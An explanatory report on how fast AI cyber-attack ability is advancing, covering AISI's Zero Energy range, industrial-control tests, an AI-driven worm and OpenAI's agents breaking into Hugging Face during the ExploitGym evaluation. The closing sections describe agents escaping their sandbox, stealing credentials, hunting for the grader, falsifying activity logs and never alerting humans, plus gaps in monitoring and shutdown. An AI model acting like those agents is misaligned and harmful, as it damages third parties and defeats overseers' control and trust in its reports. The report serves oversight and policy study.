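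AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the May results, which included the first complete runs of Cooling Tower. A newer version of Mythos Preview achieved all three, so a developer can change what a model is able to do without releasing it under a new name. These successes are better evidence of improvement than the newer version's results on The Last Ones. In only ten runs, chance alone would put it at least three runs ahead of the earlier version more than one time in ten, even if the two were equally good at The Last Ones.

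AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run, and performance was still rising at that limit. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens might get further than the agents did in these tests.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with power stations. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the simulation, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design.

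The network had separate zones for corporate work, management and research. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on individual machines and a dedicated computer for administrators. The agents began with a connection to the network but no login, and AISI gave them only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research zone. AISI planted no route to that objective, so there was no fixed list of steps to count.

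AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every run, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The newer model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100 percent. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would still complete twelve runs in a row about one time in twenty. Even 78 percent would be a very high rate against a network whose builders had tried to leave no way in.

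The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Some news coverage contrasted that run with the five months AISI had spent building the range. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and does not measure how long human attackers would need.

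The models' methods may matter more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. In the Monterrey intrusion at the start of the year, Dragos had found only techniques that were already public. By November, models could work out new techniques during an attack, at least against office systems.

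Several conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-run company:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so they did not refuse to hack as the public versions might.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was responding to alerts.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well on the simulated machines.
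- The systems lacked security fixes released from September 2026 onwards.

A setup error also helped the agents by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI therefore treats the result as an attack by an intruder who already has a foothold. It plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version. The error makes the experiment less controlled, but real networks contain such errors too. In Poland, a configuration error in a private mobile network let intruders cross from a wind farm to a heat plant.

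The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways to break in. The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up. No human expert guided them, and AISI did not measure how much better a person and a model might do together.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards disabled, which limits who could repeat the result. OpenAI says it then launched the model with tighter safeguards, and it offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it monitors. An attacker would have to get that approval dishonestly, bypass the public model's safeguards, or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability.

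AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its finding is not a prediction of whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps closed models made in spring 2026, and the jump to Zero Energy came after those.

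### Tests on industrial equipment

In October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, reported tests of AI models in an isolated OT laboratory. According to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), the models met every objective in eight scenarios. From a compromised point at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They changed their approach when blocked, and they moved physical equipment.

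This is the step that failed at Monterrey, where Claude found a gateway towards the plant but could not log in. Intruders spent six months or more in Ukrainian power companies' networks before the 2015 blackout, far longer than this took, but they had to stay hidden and were preparing to cut off three companies' customers on the same afternoon. Moving a piece of equipment in a laboratory is closer to what happened at the Norwegian dam, where intruders opened valves without needing to understand much about the river.

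A month earlier, Jones (2026) had reported in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against programmable logic controllers (PLCs) used by water utilities and other industries. This help is hard to measure because the outcome depends on the person as well as the model. An engineer who knows the controller can correct a model's mistakes, while a novice may not recognise them. Fadilpašić (2026) called the situation "not disastrous just yet" in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*.

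The figures from PLCBench, the academic test of agents on commercial PLCs, show more about where agents fail. Agents succeeded in 75 of the 240 runs, but in 98 they never got a valid reading from the controller. Leaving those out gives the success rate of the agents that could at least read the device:

75 ÷ (240 − 98) = 75 ÷ 142 ≈ 53 percent

The first obstacle was often communicating with the controller at all, and agents that managed to do so succeeded 53 percent of the time. That figure may overstate their ability, since the controllers that were easiest to read may also have been the easiest to manipulate. Still, a model that learned from manuals how to communicate with more controllers could raise its overall score considerably without understanding physical processes any better.

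The agents started with a description of the process, so PLCBench tests their ability to use knowledge of a plant more than their ability to acquire it.

### The Frenos study of attack plans

In the study with the most tests, AI models planned attacks on industrial systems but did not carry them out. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes how Frenos, a company that sells industrial security products, ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan. The models received information about potential targets and had to put together the steps to achieve a specific objective.

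Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in about 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models did so in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 percent of attempts, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2 percent.

An open-weight model unexpectedly did better than three frontier models. Perhaps those three refused some of the requests or lacked knowledge needed to plan industrial attacks. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or determine the reason. The reason matters for human control because a refusal is a safeguard that an attacker may get around, as the Monterrey intruder did by asking repeatedly, while a lack of knowledge would persist until someone trained a better model.

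Frenos scored the plans, and a sensible plan can still fail, so a 90 percent score does not mean that nine out of ten attacks would work. At Monterrey, finding the gateway, logging in and reaching the plant would have been a reasonable plan, but the intruder never found the right password. Models can also produce false information. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude's output included stolen passwords that did not work.

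The study may also understate what attackers could do. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers had guided the models with a fairly simple setup and that better tools might have improved the results. An agent that can try a step, see it fail and revise its plan has an advantage over one that must get the whole plan right without testing it. Frenos has a commercial interest in showing that industrial operators are in danger, so an independent repeat with named models would be more useful than another large set of tests by the company.

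### How well a range predicts a real attack

A simulated network without defenders may be a fair model of many utilities, though it is a poor model of a well-guarded company. A small town with two water operators probably has nobody watching its network. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) described tests in which CISA specialists broke into two real critical infrastructure organisations and gained extensive control of both networks. One organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, but the other organisation detected nothing.

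Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already scout a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily triggering alerts. The Taiwan campaign is consistent with this, since the agents' activity there looked like an ordinary security scan. Stopping pumps or locking out operators is much harder to hide than scanning, so attackers who go unnoticed at first may still be caught before they finish.

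GPT-6 Astra did less well in tests on real products than on Zero Energy, where it achieved a perfect score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes challenges in which the model must find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. The model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "elite". These rates were about two to four times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human ratings of difficulty are an unreliable guide to how hard a challenge will be for a model.

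Cheating is another reason for caution about high scores. An agent that exploits a flaw in the test instead of attacking the target can score well without the skill being measured. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But in a simulated network with no planted attack route, it can be hard to tell which flaws belong to the test and which to the target.

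A modest success rate can still be dangerous, because attackers can choose among many victims. If an agent succeeds against 30 percent of similar, poorly defended networks, the chance that it breaks into at least one of ten is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

This assumes that the attempts are independent, which favours the attacker. Networks that share a good defence may all resist the same agent, and the first victim to notice it can warn the others. But an attacker willing to disrupt any water utility can ignore the failures, unlike a government trying to black out one particular city.

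Actual attacks in 2026 used simpler methods than those the models developed in Zero Energy. In September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had released security fixes at record rates since June, but that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had appeared. That summer, models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

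Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by November 24 the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses were new. The attackers were combining widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models, or with hosted models accessed through illegal resellers. A week later, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

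The two NCSC assessments are compatible because attackers with weaker models were succeeding against familiar weaknesses and had little need to discover new ones. Zero Energy is a warning about what may happen to organisations that have fixed the familiar weaknesses, once attackers can use models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The earlier, easier ranges are already more relevant to a utility whose controllers still have factory passwords.

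Simulated networks are least useful for predicting physical damage. Outside the laboratory, far more people probe industrial devices than try to operate them. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) cites measurements by Cato Networks from September to November 2025. Cato counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read values from industrial devices, aimed at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries, while the attempts to change values came from one machine.

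Lack of knowledge may explain part of that difference, but so may lack of motive, since most people who scan the internet do not want to cause a flood. The Booz Allen tests and PLCBench suggest that an agent can make up for some of the missing knowledge. Such tests cannot measure motive, because the testers give the agent its goal.

An AI model's failure to complete an attack in a simulated network does not mean that a real plant would have been safe. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt essential services. For example, a wrong command that would only make an agent fail a simulated test could stop a pump at a water utility.

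## Why crude attacks can improve quickly, and what slows them

Several AI-assisted attacks have contained obvious mistakes. In Poland, a function that a language model probably wrote made a wiper slower. Claude has given its operators stolen passwords that did not work. In May 2026, Google described the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals planned to use it against many victims, but that their own errors probably hindered them.

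Failures like these are a poor guide to future attacks if attackers can fix them in a few months. It is less certain that they can do this at a power station than in an office network.

### Ten steps in a row

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. Suppose it has ten steps, and an agent completes each with the same reliability:

0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

When the agent succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, about nine in ten of its attacks fail and it looks clumsy. At 95 percent, more than half of its attacks succeed. Someone who counted only completed attacks would see a sudden jump, although the agent's success rate on each step had risen by only 15 percentage points.

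In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could break into a vulnerable machine, collect login details and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 percent of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 81 percent. If we assume the task had ten equally hard steps, the success rate per step would have risen from about 75 to 98 percent. The researchers tested four common kinds of weakness, so their results are weak evidence of how agents would perform against well-maintained networks.

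Real steps are not equally hard, and one bad step can hold back the whole attack. If nine steps work 99 percent of the time and the tenth works 10 percent of the time, the attack succeeds only about 9 percent of the time:

0.99⁹ × 0.10 ≈ 0.09

If one hard step still blocks an attack, further progress on the nine easy steps would achieve almost nothing. The hard step at Monterrey was a login page, but at a plant with well-separated networks it might be working out what the equipment does.

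### Second attempts and second-hand tools

An agent can also improve its chances without a better model, by trying again. If each step works 80 percent of the time and the agent gets one independent retry, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 4 percent of the time. The chance of completing all ten steps rises from 11 percent to 66 percent:

(1 − 0.2²)¹⁰ = 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

Attackers already use agents this way. Criminal and state-backed groups are building systems that troubleshoot their own failures, according to CyberInsider's report on Google's findings from September 2026. But retrying only helps if the failed attempt didn't hurt the attacker's chances. In this example, 89 percent of attacks include at least one step that fails the first time, and each failure is something a defender could notice.

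Techniques one group learns can then spread to others as software. Anthropic found that the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools, and that their own development work was mainly connecting those tools to Claude. Groups that start with a ready-made framework can skip much of that work.

By late 2026 such frameworks were in wide use. On November 13 the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned groups had used an open-source AI tool, written for authorised security testing, against organisations in ten sectors. Some of the intrusions took less than three hours from initial targeting to privileged access, according to YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026). Martin reports that, in the British NCSC's judgement, the tools these agents use provide nothing a typical attacker would not already have. So far, then, reuse has mostly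 made familiar attacks faster and more common.

Attackers can reuse some of their work against industrial equipment. A script that can stop one make of controller should work at many plants that use that controller, but a list of which stored values control which pumps at one plant is useless at the next.

### Falling costs and open-weight models

When attacks take less time and money, attackers can accept a low success rate. CyberInsider reports that one criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. The NCSC says free hacking frameworks and cheap open models have also reduced attackers' costs.

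These open models are not far behind the best hosted ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an index of cyber ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and its latest results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a Chinese model whose files became public in November performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new cyber ranges, though neither completed the hardest one.

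Utilities have about half a year between the first sign of a new ability in a hosted model and its arrival in an open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can remove. That is enough time to change passwords and disconnect modems, but not to replace controllers that a plant expected to keep for fifteen years.

Researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions have tested what an attacker could do with such a model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Older worms such as WannaCry used a fixed set of weaknesses, so owners could stop them by patching those weaknesses. The Toronto worm uses an open-weight language model to devise a separate attack for each machine, and runs the model on computers it has already taken over. CBINEWS reports that the model dated from 2025.

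The researchers ran the worm fifteen times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent, according to a summary of the study in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The worm also used public security notices to exploit three flaws that became known after the model's training ended.

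No AI company could have switched this worm off, because it never contacted one. But the researchers deliberately made the network vulnerable and did not try to make the worm stealthy. Ordinary measures such as dividing the network, isolating infected machines and installing security fixes still block its routes. The worm also needs some computers powerful enough to run a language model. A PLC has far too little computing power for that, so a worm of this design would have to attack controllers from a more powerful machine elsewhere on the network.

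### A small chance against many targets

An attacker who does not care which victim suffers can get by with a very unreliable tool. If an attack has a 2 percent chance of working against any one target, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in AISI's hardest test had a median cost of $168. At that price, a hundred attempts would cost $16,800, while the extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 usually demanded at least $75,000 from a single victim.

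The 87 percent figure is correct only if the outcomes are independent, so that success or failure at one target doesn't change the odds at the next. Real targets often share a contractor, a controller model or a default setting. If all 100 were identical, the attack would work against all of them or none. The chance of at least one success would then be only 2 percent, but that success would disable a hundred utilities at once. The average number of victims is two in both cases. Shared weaknesses therefore make both complete failure and widespread damage more likely.

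Earlier attempts also change the odds of later ones. If the attacker learns enough from the first fifty to double its chance of success to 4 percent per attempt for the rest, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises from 87 to 95 percent. If the first fifty instead alert defenders and halve the chance per attempt to 1 percent, the overall chance falls to 78 percent, which still favors the attacker. To lower the odds much further, the warning would have to come after the first few attempts, as it might if utilities reported failed break-ins immediately.

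### How much of the work people still do

According to Anthropic, people still directed the extortion campaign of summer 2025. It estimates that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort in the espionage campaign it detected that September. In one database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours, including sorting the stolen data by intelligence value, and a person then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

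Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and volume of activity, which peaked at several operations a second, faster than any person could work. But the figure depends on what one counts. Scanning a network produces thousands of small actions, while choosing a victim is a single decision that may matter more than all of them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted scepticism among security critics at the time. Anthropic called Claude's invented results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though by July 2026 the framework attackers used in Taiwan was doing at least part of the checking itself.

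In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system that needed no human approval once it was running. When a software maker releases a security fix, or patch, anyone can compare the code before and after to see where the flaw was. The system made this comparison continuously for popular web applications. When it found a probable flaw, it wrote an attack and launched it. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, notes that two months earlier Google had not seen any fully autonomous attack system in real use.

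Google found the system on an exposed server that also held stolen data. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. YAC News points out that a person still built the system and chose its targets.

The finding matters for infrastructure because plants install patches slowly. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in one software tool 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in another in less than ten hours. A published fix helps attackers more than it helps a plant that can't yet install it. So far the danger is greatest for a utility's office systems and remote-access software. Controller software is harder to compare in this way because manufacturers rarely publish its source code.

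### How fast software ability is growing

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year that comes to roughly a tenfold increase:

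2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

Public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers. Another year at the same rate would take them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. An earlier forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

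But METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and there are good reasons to doubt that operational technology (OT) will follow the same curve. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are possible, and warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Models did worse on METR's tasks requiring judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful.

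Part of an attack on a plant is easy to check. A simulator can show immediately whether a tank has overflowed, so a developer could train a model on thousands of simulated tanks. Checking whether the simulated tank behaves like the one in Braham is much harder. The doubling time therefore probably applies fairly well to breaking into a utility's office network, and perhaps to communicating with its controllers, but much less to causing a planned physical effect.

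### What slows attackers down

Differences between plants are the most lasting obstacle, although attackers can steal some of the knowledge they need, as the Iranian group did when it copied controllers' project files. According to CBINEWS, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, argues that industrial systems were partly protected because so few people understood them, and that attackers can now have an agent learn these systems instead. He is right only about knowledge that someone has written down, such as in manuals and files.

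Attackers also have few chances to practise physical effects. Someone who wants to attack a web application can install a copy and test attacks on it repeatedly in private, but they can't do the same with a regional power grid. Even the experienced group behind the 2016 attack near Kyiv made an error that may have ruined its plan. Simulation makes practice easier where the physics is simple, as with a tank and a pump. It helps less with a grid, where the outcome depends on equipment the attacker does not control and on how the operators respond.

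Failed attempts can give an attacker away. According to Riley, Google considers current attack frameworks easier to detect because agents running without restrictions leave so many traces. In OT, a failed attempt may also stop a machine, which prompts someone to inspect it. These signs protect only organisations that notice them and interpret them correctly. CISA's specialists broke into one infrastructure organisation without being detected, and staff at the smaller Polish heat plant saw their turbine stop but blamed a contractor.

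A government that can cause a blackout may choose not to, because it fears retaliation or wants to save its access for a war, as US officials suspect Volt Typhoon is doing. Better AI does not remove those reasons, but it may give the same ability to groups with less to lose. Hultquist expects groups one tier below the leading states to acquire it. Criminals who know what they are attacking also have reason to be cautious, because flooding a town attracts far more police attention than stealing a customer list.

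AI helps defenders too. Google discovered the criminals' zero-day exploit of May 2026 and told the software's maker, which issued a fix. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests this may have prevented the planned mass attack. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. A defender who finds a software flaw first can remove it for everyone.

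Plants benefit less, because they are slow to install fixes. They must also be more careful than attackers about letting AI act, because a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a pump causes the kind of disruption an attacker wants. CBINEWS reports that Ryan Whelan, who leads cyber intelligence at the consultancy Accenture, told an interviewer that teams of autonomous defensive agents might be more than a year away, and that attackers would use such teams first because they do not mind breaking things.

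### What evidence would favour each side

For ordinary software, the case for rapid improvement is now stronger than the case against it. Earlier counts of newly exploited flaws supported the sceptics. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, more than the 78 in 2024 but within the range of the previous four years. That count covers a period before the most capable models of 2026. By the end of September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

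The question is still open for physical damage, and repeating PLCBench with newer models would help answer it. If newer agents could read every controller but were no better at manipulating the process, their overall score would rise from 31 percent and level off at around 53 percent. A score well above that would mean they were getting better at controlling physical equipment. A score that stayed near 31 percent while results on office networks kept rising would support the view that OT is different.

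The time between an intruder's first access and a deliberate physical effect is worth tracking in real incidents. It was at least six months in Ukraine in 2015. If investigators found that a group with no industrial experience had used AI to cause a specific, sustained effect within days, or had done so at several differently built plants with the same tool, most of the obstacles would look weak. The obstacles would look strong if AI-assisted break-ins kept increasing for another year or two and attackers still did nothing more elaborate than stop controllers and change passwords.

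Even that second result would be hard to interpret, because attackers might have been able to do more and chosen not to.

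## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack it, whereas the people behind the Monterrey and Taiwan intrusions deliberately used AI to break in. The agents harmed no hospital or utility, but OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop them, and the records show in unusual detail why the staff did not.

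### A hacking test that went outside the laboratory

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI wanted to learn how well its models could hack before deciding what safeguards they needed, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It intended each agent to work alone, with no internet access.

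Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that were stuck exploited previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's internal software, got online and left messages for one another. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the figure of 700 was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked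 Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text. But they had read the published description of the test and believed that a grader would also check how they had obtained the text. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about the grader. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's account emphasizes the search for solutions more. The attack was pointless in either case, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method.

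The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Many recognised that this was outside their task. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours joined in anyway. One held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some of those noted that they had no obvious way to do so, and a test's designers could provide one.

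OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the enormous record, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What people saw, and what they did

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not learn how significant this was |
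| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| July 5 | Agents had overloaded a shared internal service and taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face had found an intruder | It cut off the intruder's access |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

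The clearest missed chance came on June 27. OpenAI's technical report says responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board and to reach other systems. With that evidence, the responders could have recommended a halt. Stopping that run might not have prevented the later attack, but a proper investigation could have kept OpenAI from restarting the tests in July with the underlying problem unsolved.

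Staff also lacked the automated monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, because OpenAI had not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with this incident in mind, so the estimate is a poor guide to how well the monitors would catch something unfamiliar.

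Supervisors also need reliable records. Some agents learned to falsify parts of their own activity records to try to fool the automated grader. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, and all of these entries were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors used. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

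The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped abruptly, and the investigators do not know why. Much of the activity had therefore ended before Hugging Face shut the agents out. Luck or an unrelated technical event may have limited the attack as much as any person did.

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its infrastructure, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data were affected. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files they had stored.

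This sequence helps explain a dispute over whether OpenAI noticed the activity itself. OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, that each company's security team had found the activity on its own side. California's lawyers say OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI independently detected the intrusion into its own network, but by then Hugging Face had stopped and announced the attack on its own systems.

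The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. By then, agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported that the research model's whole family had been shut down by July 23, but later found another version still running and shut it down on July 29.

OpenAI could have ended the test in June, so it lost control of its agents mainly because nobody decided to stop them. Some calls for mandatory human control include a legal requirement to have a shutdown switch, but that requirement would not have fixed this problem.

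### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

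The two steps can take up to an hour in total. In July, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to deep access across several clusters in just under 13 hours, so a response within an hour would have been soon enough to prevent much of the damage. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

Other changes make escape harder and clarify who can stop a test or approve restarting it. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened security, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. These measures are costly, but the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how well they work, because the outside investigators had no mandate to assess them.

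### California's lawsuit and the European Commission

Hugging Face's chief executive called for OpenAI to release the details of the hack and for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

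California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control. The state alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, and asks the court to impose penalties and order OpenAI to change its practices. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

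According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The Decoder offers evidence for this, reporting that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies and that Anthropic has reported agents escaping test environments to cheat. OpenAI also stresses in its technical report that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws and that several unusual conditions coincided.

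The industry-wide argument may hurt OpenAI as much as it helps, because an escape was easier to foresee if every laboratory knew that agents could behave this way. The June 27 alert is more damaging because it concerned OpenAI's own agents in this test.

According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state's complaint also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents "over 80 times" during testing. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in late July it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. OpenAI may have discovered the other cases later, and some may have been minor. But its August report describes a different internal model regaining administrator access on July 19, so the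 earlier reassurance was wrong.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. That would be harder to argue for a model whose agents broke into another company than for one that stayed in its test environment.

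### From a hacking test to a water plant

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said when announcing the suit that AI agents could hack into the power grid. The July attack is little evidence of that, since Hugging Face runs ordinary IT systems and the agents never touched industrial equipment. The attack is more relevant to whether an agent that a utility has connected to its own control systems might do something the operators never wanted.

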